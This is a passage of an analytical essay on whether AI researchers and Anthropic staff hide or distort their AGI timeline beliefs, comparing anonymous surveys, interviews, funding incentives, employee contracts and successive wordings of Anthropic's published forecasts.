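Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of AI, had a milder version of Dreyfus's experience. In 2012 he wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was only part of what an intelligent machine would need. In 2018 he shared an article on Twitter in which Bengio seemed to agree, and several AI researchers were annoyed. Zachary Lipton, a professor of AI, replied that saying something louder is not the same as saying it first, and asked what solutions Marcus had. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, answered that he and Bengio had been making the point for years but were also trying to do something about it. A DeepMind researcher told Marcus to make his case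 in conference papers instead of the New Yorker.

These replies mostly criticised Marcus's manners. Lipton and LeCun agreed with much of what he said, so they can hardly have been punishing him for the opinion itself. Their objections could still discourage other sceptics. "This method won't lead to AGI" may be true even if the speaker has no better method, but researchers who are expected to offer an alternative with every criticism will keep some criticisms to themselves.

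### What optimism could earn

Academics also had a financial reason to keep long timelines to themselves. Haigh argues that in its first decades AI produced little that anyone could sell, so the field depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. Most of the money came from the American military. For years its research agency supported well-connected laboratories without competitive review, which made a confident laboratory head especially valuable.

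Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, admitted in a 1982 magazine interview that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Dreyfus, Legg and Marcus all said what they thought and put up with the reaction, so their experiences show the consequences of candour but not whether anyone gave in to the pressure. Winston described researchers who did give in, by exaggerating AI's progress. Academics who hide short timelines would be doing the opposite. Winston didn't mention dates, though, and people who exaggerate to a funder often half believe what they say.

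Something similar happened after Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, in the early 1980s. When the project was winding down in 1992, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated its scope and the threat it posed to get more research money from the US government. These private remarks were more restrained than the earlier public claims, but they were made in hindsight and about other people.

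Funders and colleagues can push the same academic in different directions. A grant panel may like to hear that a breakthrough is near, while colleagues may scoff at the idea. The academic might then give an early date for AGI in a grant application and a late one in conversation with colleagues. Comparing only one of these statements with an anonymous survey would miss the distortion in the other.

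### What NLP researchers thought their colleagues believed

Anecdotes can't show which pressure was stronger. It would help to know what academics believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that asked NLP researchers about both in May and June 2022. The organisers, who included Bowman, wanted to compare the two. They argued that wrong guesses about colleagues' views can do harm, for instance if a young researcher avoids an important subject because they think the field doesn't value it.

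The organisers counted only people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 qualified, about 5% of the 6,323 eligible researchers. Of those 327, 73% were academics and 22% were industry researchers. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements and then guessed what share of eligible researchers would agree with each.

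| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 31–38% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

The largest error in the survey was on the first statement, which said that more data and computing power, in amounts that could exist this century, would be enough without new techniques. Respondents guessed that nearly half of their colleagues believed this, but only about one in six did, so doubters had more support than they knew. If the mistake kept anyone quiet, it was probably the doubters, who are more likely to have had long timelines than short ones.

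Part of the 30-point error may come from how people guess. Respondents chose one of five bands, each 20 points wide, and the organisers counted each choice as the middle of its band. People choosing at random would average 50%, so uncertainty alone makes an unpopular view look more popular than it is. Respondents were indeed unsure, and the few who felt completely confident made the largest errors on average.

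Random guessing can't explain the answers about linguistic structure, however. Half the respondents thought that some important problems would need it, and random guesses of that share would also have averaged 50%. The actual guesses averaged at least 12 points lower, so respondents do seem to have underestimated how many of their colleagues thought scale was not enough.

Respondents' guesses about their peers' views on AGI were about right. Michael and colleagues found that 58% of respondents thought understanding AGI's development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards AGI. Because both figures are close to half, even uninformed guesses would have been fairly accurate. But if the people who took AGI seriously had believed they were a small minority, the guesses should have been well below 58%.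 So by 2022, NLP researchers as a group did not show pluralistic ignorance about AGI's importance.

None of this shows that anyone falsified a view. The organisers asked respondents what they believed and what they thought others believed, but not what they themselves said in public. A researcher could have criticised scaling in every talk and still have assumed that half the field disagreed. Researchers may have got that impression because enthusiasts were more vocal, or because big companies' announcements got more attention than anyone else's views.

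In the survey by Michael and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. The organisers suggested that critics might be less willing to speak up in public, or that their colleagues might hear them and wrongly dismiss them as unrepresentative. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Respondents also underestimated, by more than 15 points, how many of their colleagues thought that NLP research had been good for the world.

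The sample also leaned heavily towards Twitter users. About 37% of respondents had heard about the survey there, and 76% either posted about research on it or followed others who did. Twitter users probably saw more from the most outspoken people than other researchers did, so they may have misjudged their field more badly. Believers in scaling may also have been less likely to fill in the survey, in which case their true share was higher than 17% and the guesses were less mistaken than they look. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and researchers in Asia were underrepresented.

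Nobody in the survey gave a date for AGI, and respondents' views on scaling are only a rough substitute for one. A researcher who rejects the scaling statement could still expect AGI by 2035 because they think someone will invent a better technique, while one who accepts it might not expect the necessary computers until 2090.

### Academic scepticism since ChatGPT

The NLP survey closed about five months before ChatGPT came out, so it records the field's norms before researchers had to explain their work to the general public. By 2025 the argument about timelines was public. Barfield (2025) reported on it for a news agency that March in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*.

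In a survey of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's oldest academic societies, more than three-quarters of respondents thought the methods behind today's AI were unlikely to lead to AGI, according to a New York Times passage reproduced in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?*. An academic who says that AGI is far off can cite that majority, while one who predicts it for 2029 appears to contradict it. The question was about methods, though, and some of those respondents may expect better methods soon. In Kuran's model, support from others makes a view easier to declare, so the pressure would fall on academics with short timelines.

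Company executives, however, may have made terms like "superintelligence" more respectable. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that she had thought of superintelligence as something "you definitely shouldn't mention if you want to be taken seriously in public". Then she noticed chief executives using the word freely. Grace works outside the universities and was giving her own impression, so her remark is weak evidence of what a professor can safely say to a hiring committee.

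Measuring self-censorship would require asking academics whether they withhold their AGI timelines and when they think their colleagues expect AGI. Neither the society's question about methods nor Grace's remark measures it. The answers might well differ by field and year. In 2022, NLP researchers who doubted scaling underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them, but by 2025 researchers with short timelines may have had more to fear.

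## What AI company staff risk by stating long or short timelines

An AI company employee who tells a reporter that AGI is 20 years away may be contradicting the chief executive and undermining the reason some investors bought shares. According to the preference-falsification hypothesis, many employees with such views therefore keep quiet or name an earlier date. But AI companies also have reasons to play down early dates, since a government that took those dates seriously might restrict what the companies can build.

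### The argument that early dates bring in money

In 2019 a critic of short timelines argued online that forecasts from AI organisations were systematically too early. Her first argument was that funders will pay more for a project that could succeed in ten years than for one that needs fifty, so leaders who promise quick success raise more money, whether or not they are right. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that scientists would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union later funded the project generously, but the prediction turned out to be wrong.

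An organisation can also raise money by predicting that a competitor or a foreign government will build AGI soon, then asking for funds to get there first. The critic saw a precedent in the American computer scientists who may have exaggerated the threat from Japan's Fifth Generation project.

She also described an AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. Outsiders cannot check such a forecast, because the organisation would look the same to them whether its secret reasons were excellent, poor or non-existent.

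She also thought that the field's treatment of critics protected early forecasts. People told Gary Marcus to offer a solution or to make his case in conference papers, which meant using the field's own channels. Investors and journalists rarely read those, so they would go on hearing the optimistic forecast without the objections.

She did not think that most of those involved were consciously lying. She mainly blamed motivated reasoning, a kind of self-deception in which people are less strict about arguments for conclusions they want to be true. Her argument therefore fits the hypothesis about company staff poorly, although it is often the first one people cite. If she was right, the dates that company staff give publicly and anonymously could agree closely and both be too early.

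### What her critics replied

The best reply was that she had looked for pressure in only one direction. One participant in the discussion said he could imagine an equally convincing essay about pressure towards long timelines, and that evidence one would find either way should not change anyone's mind. Suppose a determined essayist has a 95% chance of finding five good examples of pressure towards short timelines if that pressure is the stronger of the two, and a 90% chance if it is the weaker. A reader who starts out 50% confident that it is the stronger should move to about 51% after reading the five examples.

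The same participant suggested asking AI researchers which views they would feel uncomfortable stating. The critic answered that courts let each side present its own case, and that she could not honestly have written the opposite essay. She added that finding a second distortion doesn't remove the first. She was right, but nobody had measured either pressure, so it was unclear which way forecasts were biased overall.

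Others described why researchers might feel pressure to state long timelines instead. Researchers who remembered the AI winters associated short timelines with hype and feared another loss of funding. Yann LeCun, one of those who had rebuked Marcus, regularly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away, so he was hardly defending short timelines. A company could also say that AGI was remote but that narrower AI would transform industry, which would attract much of the same investment and raise fewer awkward questions about danger.

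Some participants defended secrecy. A physicist who thought in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible had good reason not to explain why in public. One participant proposed a compromise in which forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they are holding back. Readers still couldn't check the withheld reasoning, but they would know roughly how much they were taking on trust.

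Six years later, a participant who had been sceptical of the boosters wrote of having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. Whatever their motives, the boosters had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI. A financial motive for an early forecast is a reason to check the forecast, but doesn't make it wrong.

### Shares and the chief executive's forecast

Company staff now have much more money at stake. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and a market value of about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. The value then fell towards $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, an employee's shares worth $1 million at the end of that first day would be worth about $570,000. If part of the share price depends on investors expecting AGI soon, staff could lose a lot of money when investors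 stop expecting it.

Yet a junior engineer can't protect those shares by misstating a date, because one engineer's opinion won't move the price of a trillion-dollar company. Kuran left the outcome out of his equation for the same reason. Shares probably influence ordinary staff less directly. Believing in a late date is unpleasant for someone whose savings depend on an early one, which encourages self-deception. Colleagues whose savings are also at stake may not welcome a doubter, which encourages falsification.

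Some staff have promised to give much of this money away. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former employee writing from memory about 2022 and 2023 says a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. A pledge reduces what the employee personally gains from a high share price, but it may not reduce their wish for one, since a higher price means more money for a cause they care about.

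A chief executive is in a different position, because investors do act on what the chief executive predicts. Big Technology's profile of Dario Amodei, based on more than two dozen interviews, described Anthropic as a company that would rise and fall with the strength of AI technology. It also set out to explain why his timeline was "shorter than so many others'". Once a leader is known for an early date, an employee who gives a later one also contradicts the leader. A reporter could turn "probably around 2040" into a headline about a split at the company, and the employee would have to explain it at work.

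### A company with a mission

Amodei works hard to give his staff a shared purpose. He told Fortune (2026) that he could no longer weigh in on every technical decision and concentrated on the mission and values instead. He speaks to the whole company at a biweekly meeting called a "DVQ", or Dario Vision Quest. He thought the company had done an extraordinarily good job of "making everyone feel the mission". Palazzolo wrote in *The Cult of Anthropic* that Anthropic had perhaps the most ideologically devoted staff of any company building AI models, and that some researchers called it "cultish".

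Devotion could make it risky to express doubt about short timelines, but this depends on what people are devoted to. Anthropic's stated mission is about making AI safe, and someone can work on that wholeheartedly while expecting AGI in 2045. Doubt would be riskier if colleagues used an early date to justify the work itself, for example by arguing that the company has to build dangerous technology now because others will within two years. An employee who said "2045" would then seem to be questioning why the company exists.

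Companies can also hire people who already agree with them. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Anthropic's interviewers asked job candidates a blunt question about money because Amodei worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. If the company succeeds in hiring believers, and believers tend to have short timelines, its staff will give early dates for AGI without any pressure. This selection effect would produce the same public statements as fear among staff would.

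The norm inside the company may also be less uniform than outsiders think. Nolan reported that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Her sources were three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. A researcher who joined in 2021 to prevent a catastrophe and a salesperson who joined in 2026 before the share sale may hear the same talks but fear different reactions to predicting a late date for AGI, and an average over all 5,000 employees could hide that difference.

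### What staff have agreed not to say

Many employers limit what staff can say through two kinds of contract term. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal what they learned at work, and a non-disparagement term forbids them to criticise the company, sometimes even after they leave. Neither obviously covers a prediction of when AGI will arrive. Saying "I think it will take until 2045" reveals no secret, and a company would look foolish if it treated the statement as criticism.

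Employees who state a timeline can run into trouble when someone asks them to explain it. Their best reason might be that an unreleased model did worse than its developers had hoped, which is confidential and may also count as disparagement. They can then give a date without the main reason for it, or say nothing. Many people would say nothing, especially if they were unsure how a lawyer would read their contract.

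Vendrov's memoir shows how such an agreement can influence what people publish. He says he focused on emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He left out other things, and readers can't tell whether they would have made Anthropic look better or worse.

Contracts restrict people with short timelines too. If an unreleased model has done surprisingly well, an employee may move their forecast from 2035 to 2029 and be unable to explain the change. That employee would have real secret reasons, though the 2019 critic thought such reasons were a convenient excuse. Contracts therefore make company staff's public statements fewer and harder to check, but don't clearly make the dates staff give earlier or later.

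### Why staff might hide a short timeline

Anthropic's stock market debut also showed why a company might prefer its staff not to talk about early dates for AGI. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters stood outside its San Francisco headquarters that day and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. An employee who publicly predicted AGI for 2028 would help the protesters' case.

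In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned about alarming the public. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024, and that their quasi-religious language made a backlash inevitable. He also wrote that government rules can destroy economic value and should impose as little burden as possible. He still gave a short timeline in the same essay, but an employee who followed his advice about tone might well leave the date out of a public talk, or say "in the coming years" when they mean 2028.

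Fear of regulation is also a complicated motive, because AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a draft AI bill by Anthropic that leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, on which it was based. He was unsure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. A company that wants a particular law passed needs legislators to think AGI is close enough to require one, but if they think it is very close, they may pass something much stricter.

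Executives also risk lawsuits from investors. If an executive promises AGI in 2027 and it doesn't arrive, shareholders can quote that date in court. Promising that AGI is far away could also cause legal trouble if the company knew otherwise. The safest course is to name no firm date and to say "could" instead of "will". Fear of lawsuits therefore explains vague statements better than claims that AGI is far away.

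### Three versions of Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic's best-known forecast, that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, has several versions, and the firmest came after the original. Amodei gave the original in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic answered a request from the White House's science office for ideas about AI policy. It wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). In a later blog post about the submission, Anthropic made a stronger claim, replacing "could" with "we expect" and "2027" with "early 2027". It attributed this claim to Amodei's essay, which contains no such statement.

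Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who wrote Redwood Research's November 2025 analysis of the forecast, called the discrepancy strange and suggested what probabilities a reader might infer from the different wordings.

| Where | Wording | Probability it suggests to Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | A substantial chance, perhaps over 25% |
| Submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | The same |
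| Another sentence in the submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Perhaps 80% by January 2029 |
| Blog post, March 2025 | "we expect", with late 2026 or early 2027 as the date | Over 50% |

One person could honestly make the first three statements. Someone who gives powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving by the spring of 2027 and an 80% chance by January 2029 thinks it will most likely arrive between those dates. That person could also say that it might come as soon as late 2026 and, with some confidence, that it will come during the administration. The blog post is the exception, because this person thinks there is a 75% chance that powerful AI won't have arrived by early 2027.

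Anthropic had a motive for the stronger wording. In the submission, it asked the government to tighten controls on chip exports, add 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027 and use AI throughout the federal government. The power and the government contracts would help Anthropic's business, and all three requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. It also asked for more government capacity to test AI models, including its own, for national security risks, which less obviously serves its interests.

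But anyone at Anthropic who wanted to exaggerate the date to win these requests would have had most reason to do it in the submission, which has the weaker wording about late 2026. The stronger wording is in a blog post summary for the general public, and someone shortening a careful sentence might easily have dropped the "could" by accident. Or a senior person at Anthropic may have expected powerful AI by early 2027 and approved the post because it matched that expectation. The three texts show that a company can publish two different forecasts in the same month, but they don't show what anyone there privately believed.

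### What Greenblatt thought of the forecast

Greenblatt was less interested in motives than in whether the forecast was right. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50% and worked out what powerful AI would have to be able to do. His list was all or nearly all AI research without human help, most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, and nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory. He put the chance of this by early 2027 at around 6%, although he thought that AI at least this capable was more likely than not within ten years.

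To work out what 2026 would look like if Anthropic was right, he then compressed the schedule of the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers five times as fast by September 2026 and replace them by December. It would take over AI research as a whole in February 2027, and powerful AI would follow in March.

His main objection was that this was much faster than the existing trend. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. Greenblatt extended METR's trend and projected that at the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on tasks of about 16 hours. That is impressive, but a research engineer's job includes projects of several months. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 on the compressed schedule. He admitted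 that the trend was short and might be a poor guide. He also granted that people who had watched AI go from useless to decent at such work in 18 months had some reason to expect more.

Amodei had made one earlier prediction that outsiders could check sooner, saying in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt believed this had not come true by the deadline, though he called the situation complicated and thought the share of code was a bad measure anyway. He asked Anthropic for more near-term predictions so that people would not have to wait until mid-2027 to learn who was right.

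Greenblatt's 6% is not evidence that Amodei was insincere, because two people can look at the same trend and disagree by this much. Greenblatt never suggested that he was insincere, either. A footnote in the same analysis is more relevant to preference falsification. In it, Greenblatt wrote that he knew of nobody at Anthropic with timelines this short except Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder. He added that many people there probably expected powerful AI only somewhat later.

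### Why the silence of other staff is hard to read

The footnote is one outsider's impression, and its value as evidence depends on how many employees' timelines he knew. Suppose he knew the timelines of 20 randomly chosen employees. The chance that none of them agreed with Amodei would be about one in a million if half the company agreed with him, and 36% if 5% did. His remark would then be strong evidence that Amodei's forecast was not the majority view, but weak evidence that hardly anyone shared it.

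His acquaintances are not a random sample, though. A researcher at an AI safety organisation is likely to know other safety researchers, who may have longer or shorter timelines than the people training the models. Employees may also tell a friendly outsider what they think he will find reasonable. And "this short" is a narrow category that excludes an employee with a median of 2029, which most people would still consider a very short timeline.

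Most Anthropic employees have never published an AGI date, and outsiders cannot tell which of several reasons explains a given employee's silence. Some may disagree with Amodei and be afraid to say so, as the hypothesis predicts. Others may disagree by two years and not think the difference is worth raising. Employees who agree with him have little reason to repeat what he has already said publicly, and those who agree because of an unreleased model are not free to explain why. The company's accountants and lawyers may never have thought about the question.

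If fear were the main reason, employees should give clearly later dates when they are anonymous, and perhaps also after they have left and sold their shares. Anthropic has since surveyed its own staff about what AI will be able to do, which is more informative than their silence. Statements from departing employees are harder to interpret, because people who resign in protest are often worried that AI is moving too fast, while those who leave because they find the forecasts silly may take another job without saying why.

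### What Anthropic's leaders have said since

Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like the early-2027 forecast. The Dwarkesh Podcast introduced its February 2026 interview with Amodei by saying he thought "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI, was just a few years away.

Amodei wrote "one to two years" in his January 2026 essay and presented it as something he had already written in *Machines of Loving Grace*. When that earlier essay came out in October 2024, the phrase meant October 2025 to October 2026. In January 2026 it meant January 2027 to January 2028. The range had moved 15 months later in the 15 months between the essays, but a reader who remembered only the phrase would think nothing had changed.

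Amodei may have updated his forecast as time passed. Ines would do the same if 2027 and 2028 went by without AGI, since all her remaining probability would lie in later years. But an executive who had learned that "one to two years" gets attention could also keep saying it whatever he believed. Published probabilities for particular years would help distinguish the two cases, because a forecaster who had honestly changed his mind could show which years had lost probability and which had gained it.

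## What anonymous surveys and named statements show

Readers can't tell from a public forecast alone whether it matches the forecaster's real view. One check is to compare the dates people volunteer in public with the dates similar people give in surveys. In 2015, AI Impacts made this comparison using several surveys and a collection of published predictions about human-level AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The survey dates were zero to two decades later than the published ones, and AI Impacts summarized the difference as roughly a decade.

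The hypothesis predicts the opposite for academics. It does predict this direction for company staff, but the comparison dates from years before Anthropic existed.

AI Impacts described its comparison as rough and did not try to control for most other differences between the groups. The people who published predictions may have made them in different years from the people who answered surveys, or meant something different by human-level AI. Either difference could easily move a group's median prediction by ten years.

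Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had made a similar comparison and also found later dates in surveys. AI Impacts objected that most of the public statements they used came from recent decades, while all the survey answers came from 1973. This mismatch probably didn't create the gap, because very early public predictions in the MIRI collection, which Armstrong and Sotala also used, were if anything more optimistic than later ones. Matching the years would therefore have widened the gap, but left very few statements to compare.

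### Why people with early dates publish more

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that the gap arises because people who expect AI soon are more likely to put a date on record, an explanation that doesn't suppose anyone lied. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write about it, and publishers like alarming books, but someone who expects it in a century will probably write about something else.

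Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five have no reason to. If each date falls in the middle of its decade, the average published prediction is 2025 and the average belief is 2050, even though every author has been honest.

Careless record-keeping can have the same effect. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would be able to pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029. The MIRI collection counted Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but not Kapor's "no". Another group was apparently asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The collection kept only the "within 70 years" answers, so the group's recorded prediction would have been about 70 years almost regardless of what its members believed.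 AI Impacts tried to remove such errors.

Surveys should suffer less from these problems. People usually decide to take part before they see the questions, and then answer whatever they are asked. Someone who wants to be known for a bold forecast also gains little from answering anonymously. But surveys and named statements share another bias, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers.

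AI Impacts concluded that selective publication makes the median public statement less than a decade too early. That estimate assumes surveys and statements differ for no other reason, but preference falsification would be one. Suppose selective publication makes academics' public dates 15 years too early on average, and fear of ridicule makes them 6 years too late. The comparison would show public dates 9 years too early, and an analyst would miss the effect of ridicule. Public dates that are earlier than survey dates therefore don't rule out academics hiding short timelines, though they do suggest that any such hiding before 2015 was too weak to outweigh the effects that make public dates earlier.

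### What AI authors said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a much larger set of anonymous answers. The survey, held in autumn 2023, had 2,778 participants who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. To keep it short, the organisers put most questions to only some participants. They combined 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to estimate a 10% chance that it would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 people who answered about full automation of labour (FAOL) collectively gave a 50% chance by 2116.

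The 50% date for HLMI hardly moved between surveys, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The organisers had also widened the survey from two venues to six, but they found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

This jump is evidence against the idea that many academics had privately expected AGI soon and ChatGPT merely made it respectable to say so. If that were true, their public statements should have changed a lot and their anonymous answers much less. But the anonymous answers changed sharply, in the same year that Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in public, so most of the change was probably a real change of belief. Some of it could still be greater candour, since respondents who distrusted the promise of anonymity may have felt freer to give an early date once others had done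 so.

The jump also shows how quickly a survey goes out of date. A professor's 2026 interview differs from the 2023 survey's 2047 figure in timing as well as setting. The anonymous date shifted more between 2022 and 2023 than AI Impacts thought selective publication shifted predicted dates.

The organisers asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Forty-four per cent said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". If many researchers had secretly held short timelines and thought they were alone, more should have chosen "a lot". But the organisers didn't ask whether respondents thought their colleagues' dates were earlier or later than their own. Respondents' forecasts also varied widely, so some of those who said "not much" were probably wrong about how typical their views were.

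### Researchers who answered an interviewer

A set of interviews from February and March 2022 is a useful comparison for that year's survey. The interviewer spoke to 97 machine-learning researchers and chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences from which the survey drew its respondents. The two groups were therefore similar, but the interviewer knew who the interviewees were.

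The interviewer described AI that might be able to replace people in all current jobs, including those of chief executives and scientists, and asked whether and when it would exist. If people who named several periods are counted under the earliest, 19 said within 50 years, 24 said 50 to 200 years, 9 said more than 200 years and 21 said never. Another 20 gave a very wide range, and 4 had no clear answer. Among the 73 with a definite answer, the median answer was 50 to 200 years, or between 2072 and 2222.

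Whether researchers named later dates to an interviewer than on an anonymous survey depends on the milestone. Anonymous respondents in 2022 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060. Interviewees named later dates, which would suggest that they were hiding short timelines, as the hypothesis predicts for academics. But the same survey's 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2164, which is well inside the interviewees' range, so there is no clear gap. FAOL is probably the better match, because the interviewer asked about jobs.

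The interviews also allow a rough comparison of academic and industry researchers. About 68% of the interviewees were academics, 22% worked in industry and 7% did both. Among those who expected such AI eventually, the groups with later dates contained a larger share of academics, although the pattern was noisy and didn't extend to people who said "never". Academics and industry researchers seem to have disagreed somewhat even when talking to the same interviewer, which suggests that at least part of their public disagreement is sincere. Only 21 interviewees worked purely in industry, so it is hard to conclude more.

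### Surveys since 2024

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers with AI papers on a popular online archive in the summer of 2024. They emailed 99,516 people and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis used 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited. In the sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector.

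O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for forecasts, because they thought earlier surveys had treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They asked which one thing about AI worried respondents most. About 3% named a risk to humanity's existence, while 5% named hype. Even on a survey form, then, some researchers regard exaggerated claims as AI's biggest problem, and a colleague who announces a short timeline may have to face them. The answers don't reveal respondents' own timelines, since someone who expects AGI in 2029 might worry most about jobs or misuse.

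The survey in which three-quarters of respondents from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted current methods is a little closer to the question of timing, although it asked about methods, not dates. It covered 475 people, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. If academics routinely expressed doubts in public that they didn't hold in private, the survey should have found more believers than it did.

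In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute published the results in June.

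The assumption makes these dates earlier than ordinary medians. Suppose an expert gives the milestone an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The expert's overall probability of arrival by 2050 is then 40%, so their ordinary median is later than 2050.

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because most of them don't depend on AI researchers for jobs or on AI companies for shares. If the experts on the confidential panel were still shifting their dates heavily towards their profession's norm, one might expect them to differ from superforecasters by more than three years, which is a small gap for forecasts this far ahead. This isn't conclusive, though, because superforecasters may give a lot of weight to what experts say.

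### Anthropic's poll of its own staff

Anthropic polled its employees from 9 to 12 August 2026, and 1,334 answered. That month, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the employees who answered expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

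*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives details that complicate the comparison. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis left them out, so the 39% probably equals 31% to 34% of everyone who saw the question. Staff could skip questions but could not answer "don't know". When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, the figure for a Nobel-level discovery was 44%.

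Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November. If it was about that size in August, roughly a quarter of its employees took part in the poll. Respondents came from every department, but the analysts didn't weight their answers to match the whole workforce. Employees who find the forecasts silly may also have been less willing to respond.

The company ran the poll itself, which matters more for the hypothesis. An employee who feared contradicting Amodei in a newspaper might also hesitate to do so on a form that goes to their employer. The 91% should therefore not be treated like a figure collected by outsiders with a firm guarantee of anonymity. But the study repeatedly states that the answers are not company plans or official forecasts, so respondents were not asked to speak for Anthropic.

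Other answers give some reason to think the staff were sincere. They largely agreed with the public about what AI can do now, although people trying to promote their employer's product would have had good reason to exaggerate its present abilities too. Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, which is an awkward prediction for an AI company's employees to make. The staff were also optimistic on more than one question. When the analysts entered people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's answers implied US economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, against 5.4% for the median adult.

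The study attributes the difference mainly to experience. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. The study also cites a companion report on changes in employment and productivity inside Anthropic to explain staff's expectations. People who have watched AI take over much of a colleague's work may sincerely expect it to take over the rest.

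O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology that predicts the reverse, that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. A 91% majority suggests little uncertainty. Direct experience could produce such a majority without any employee misreporting their views, but so could hiring people who already believe in fast progress, or giving them shares whose value depends on it.

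### Named forecasts beside the surveys

The table lists forecasts by named people alongside the survey results. Hinton's and Bengio's forecasts are from 2023, so that year's survey is the fairest comparison for them. The table omits statements that give no specific timeframe, such as LeCun's earlier claims that AGI was very far away.

| Who | Setting | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | Anonymous survey, autumn 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
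| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, academics | On the record, 2023 | Human-level AI | 2028 to 2043 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | On the record, September 2025 | Powerful AI | About early 2027 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Company podcast, 2025 | Minimal AGI | About 2027, with a range of 2026 to 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Own essay, January 2026 | Powerful AI | Possibly 2027 to early 2028, possibly much later |
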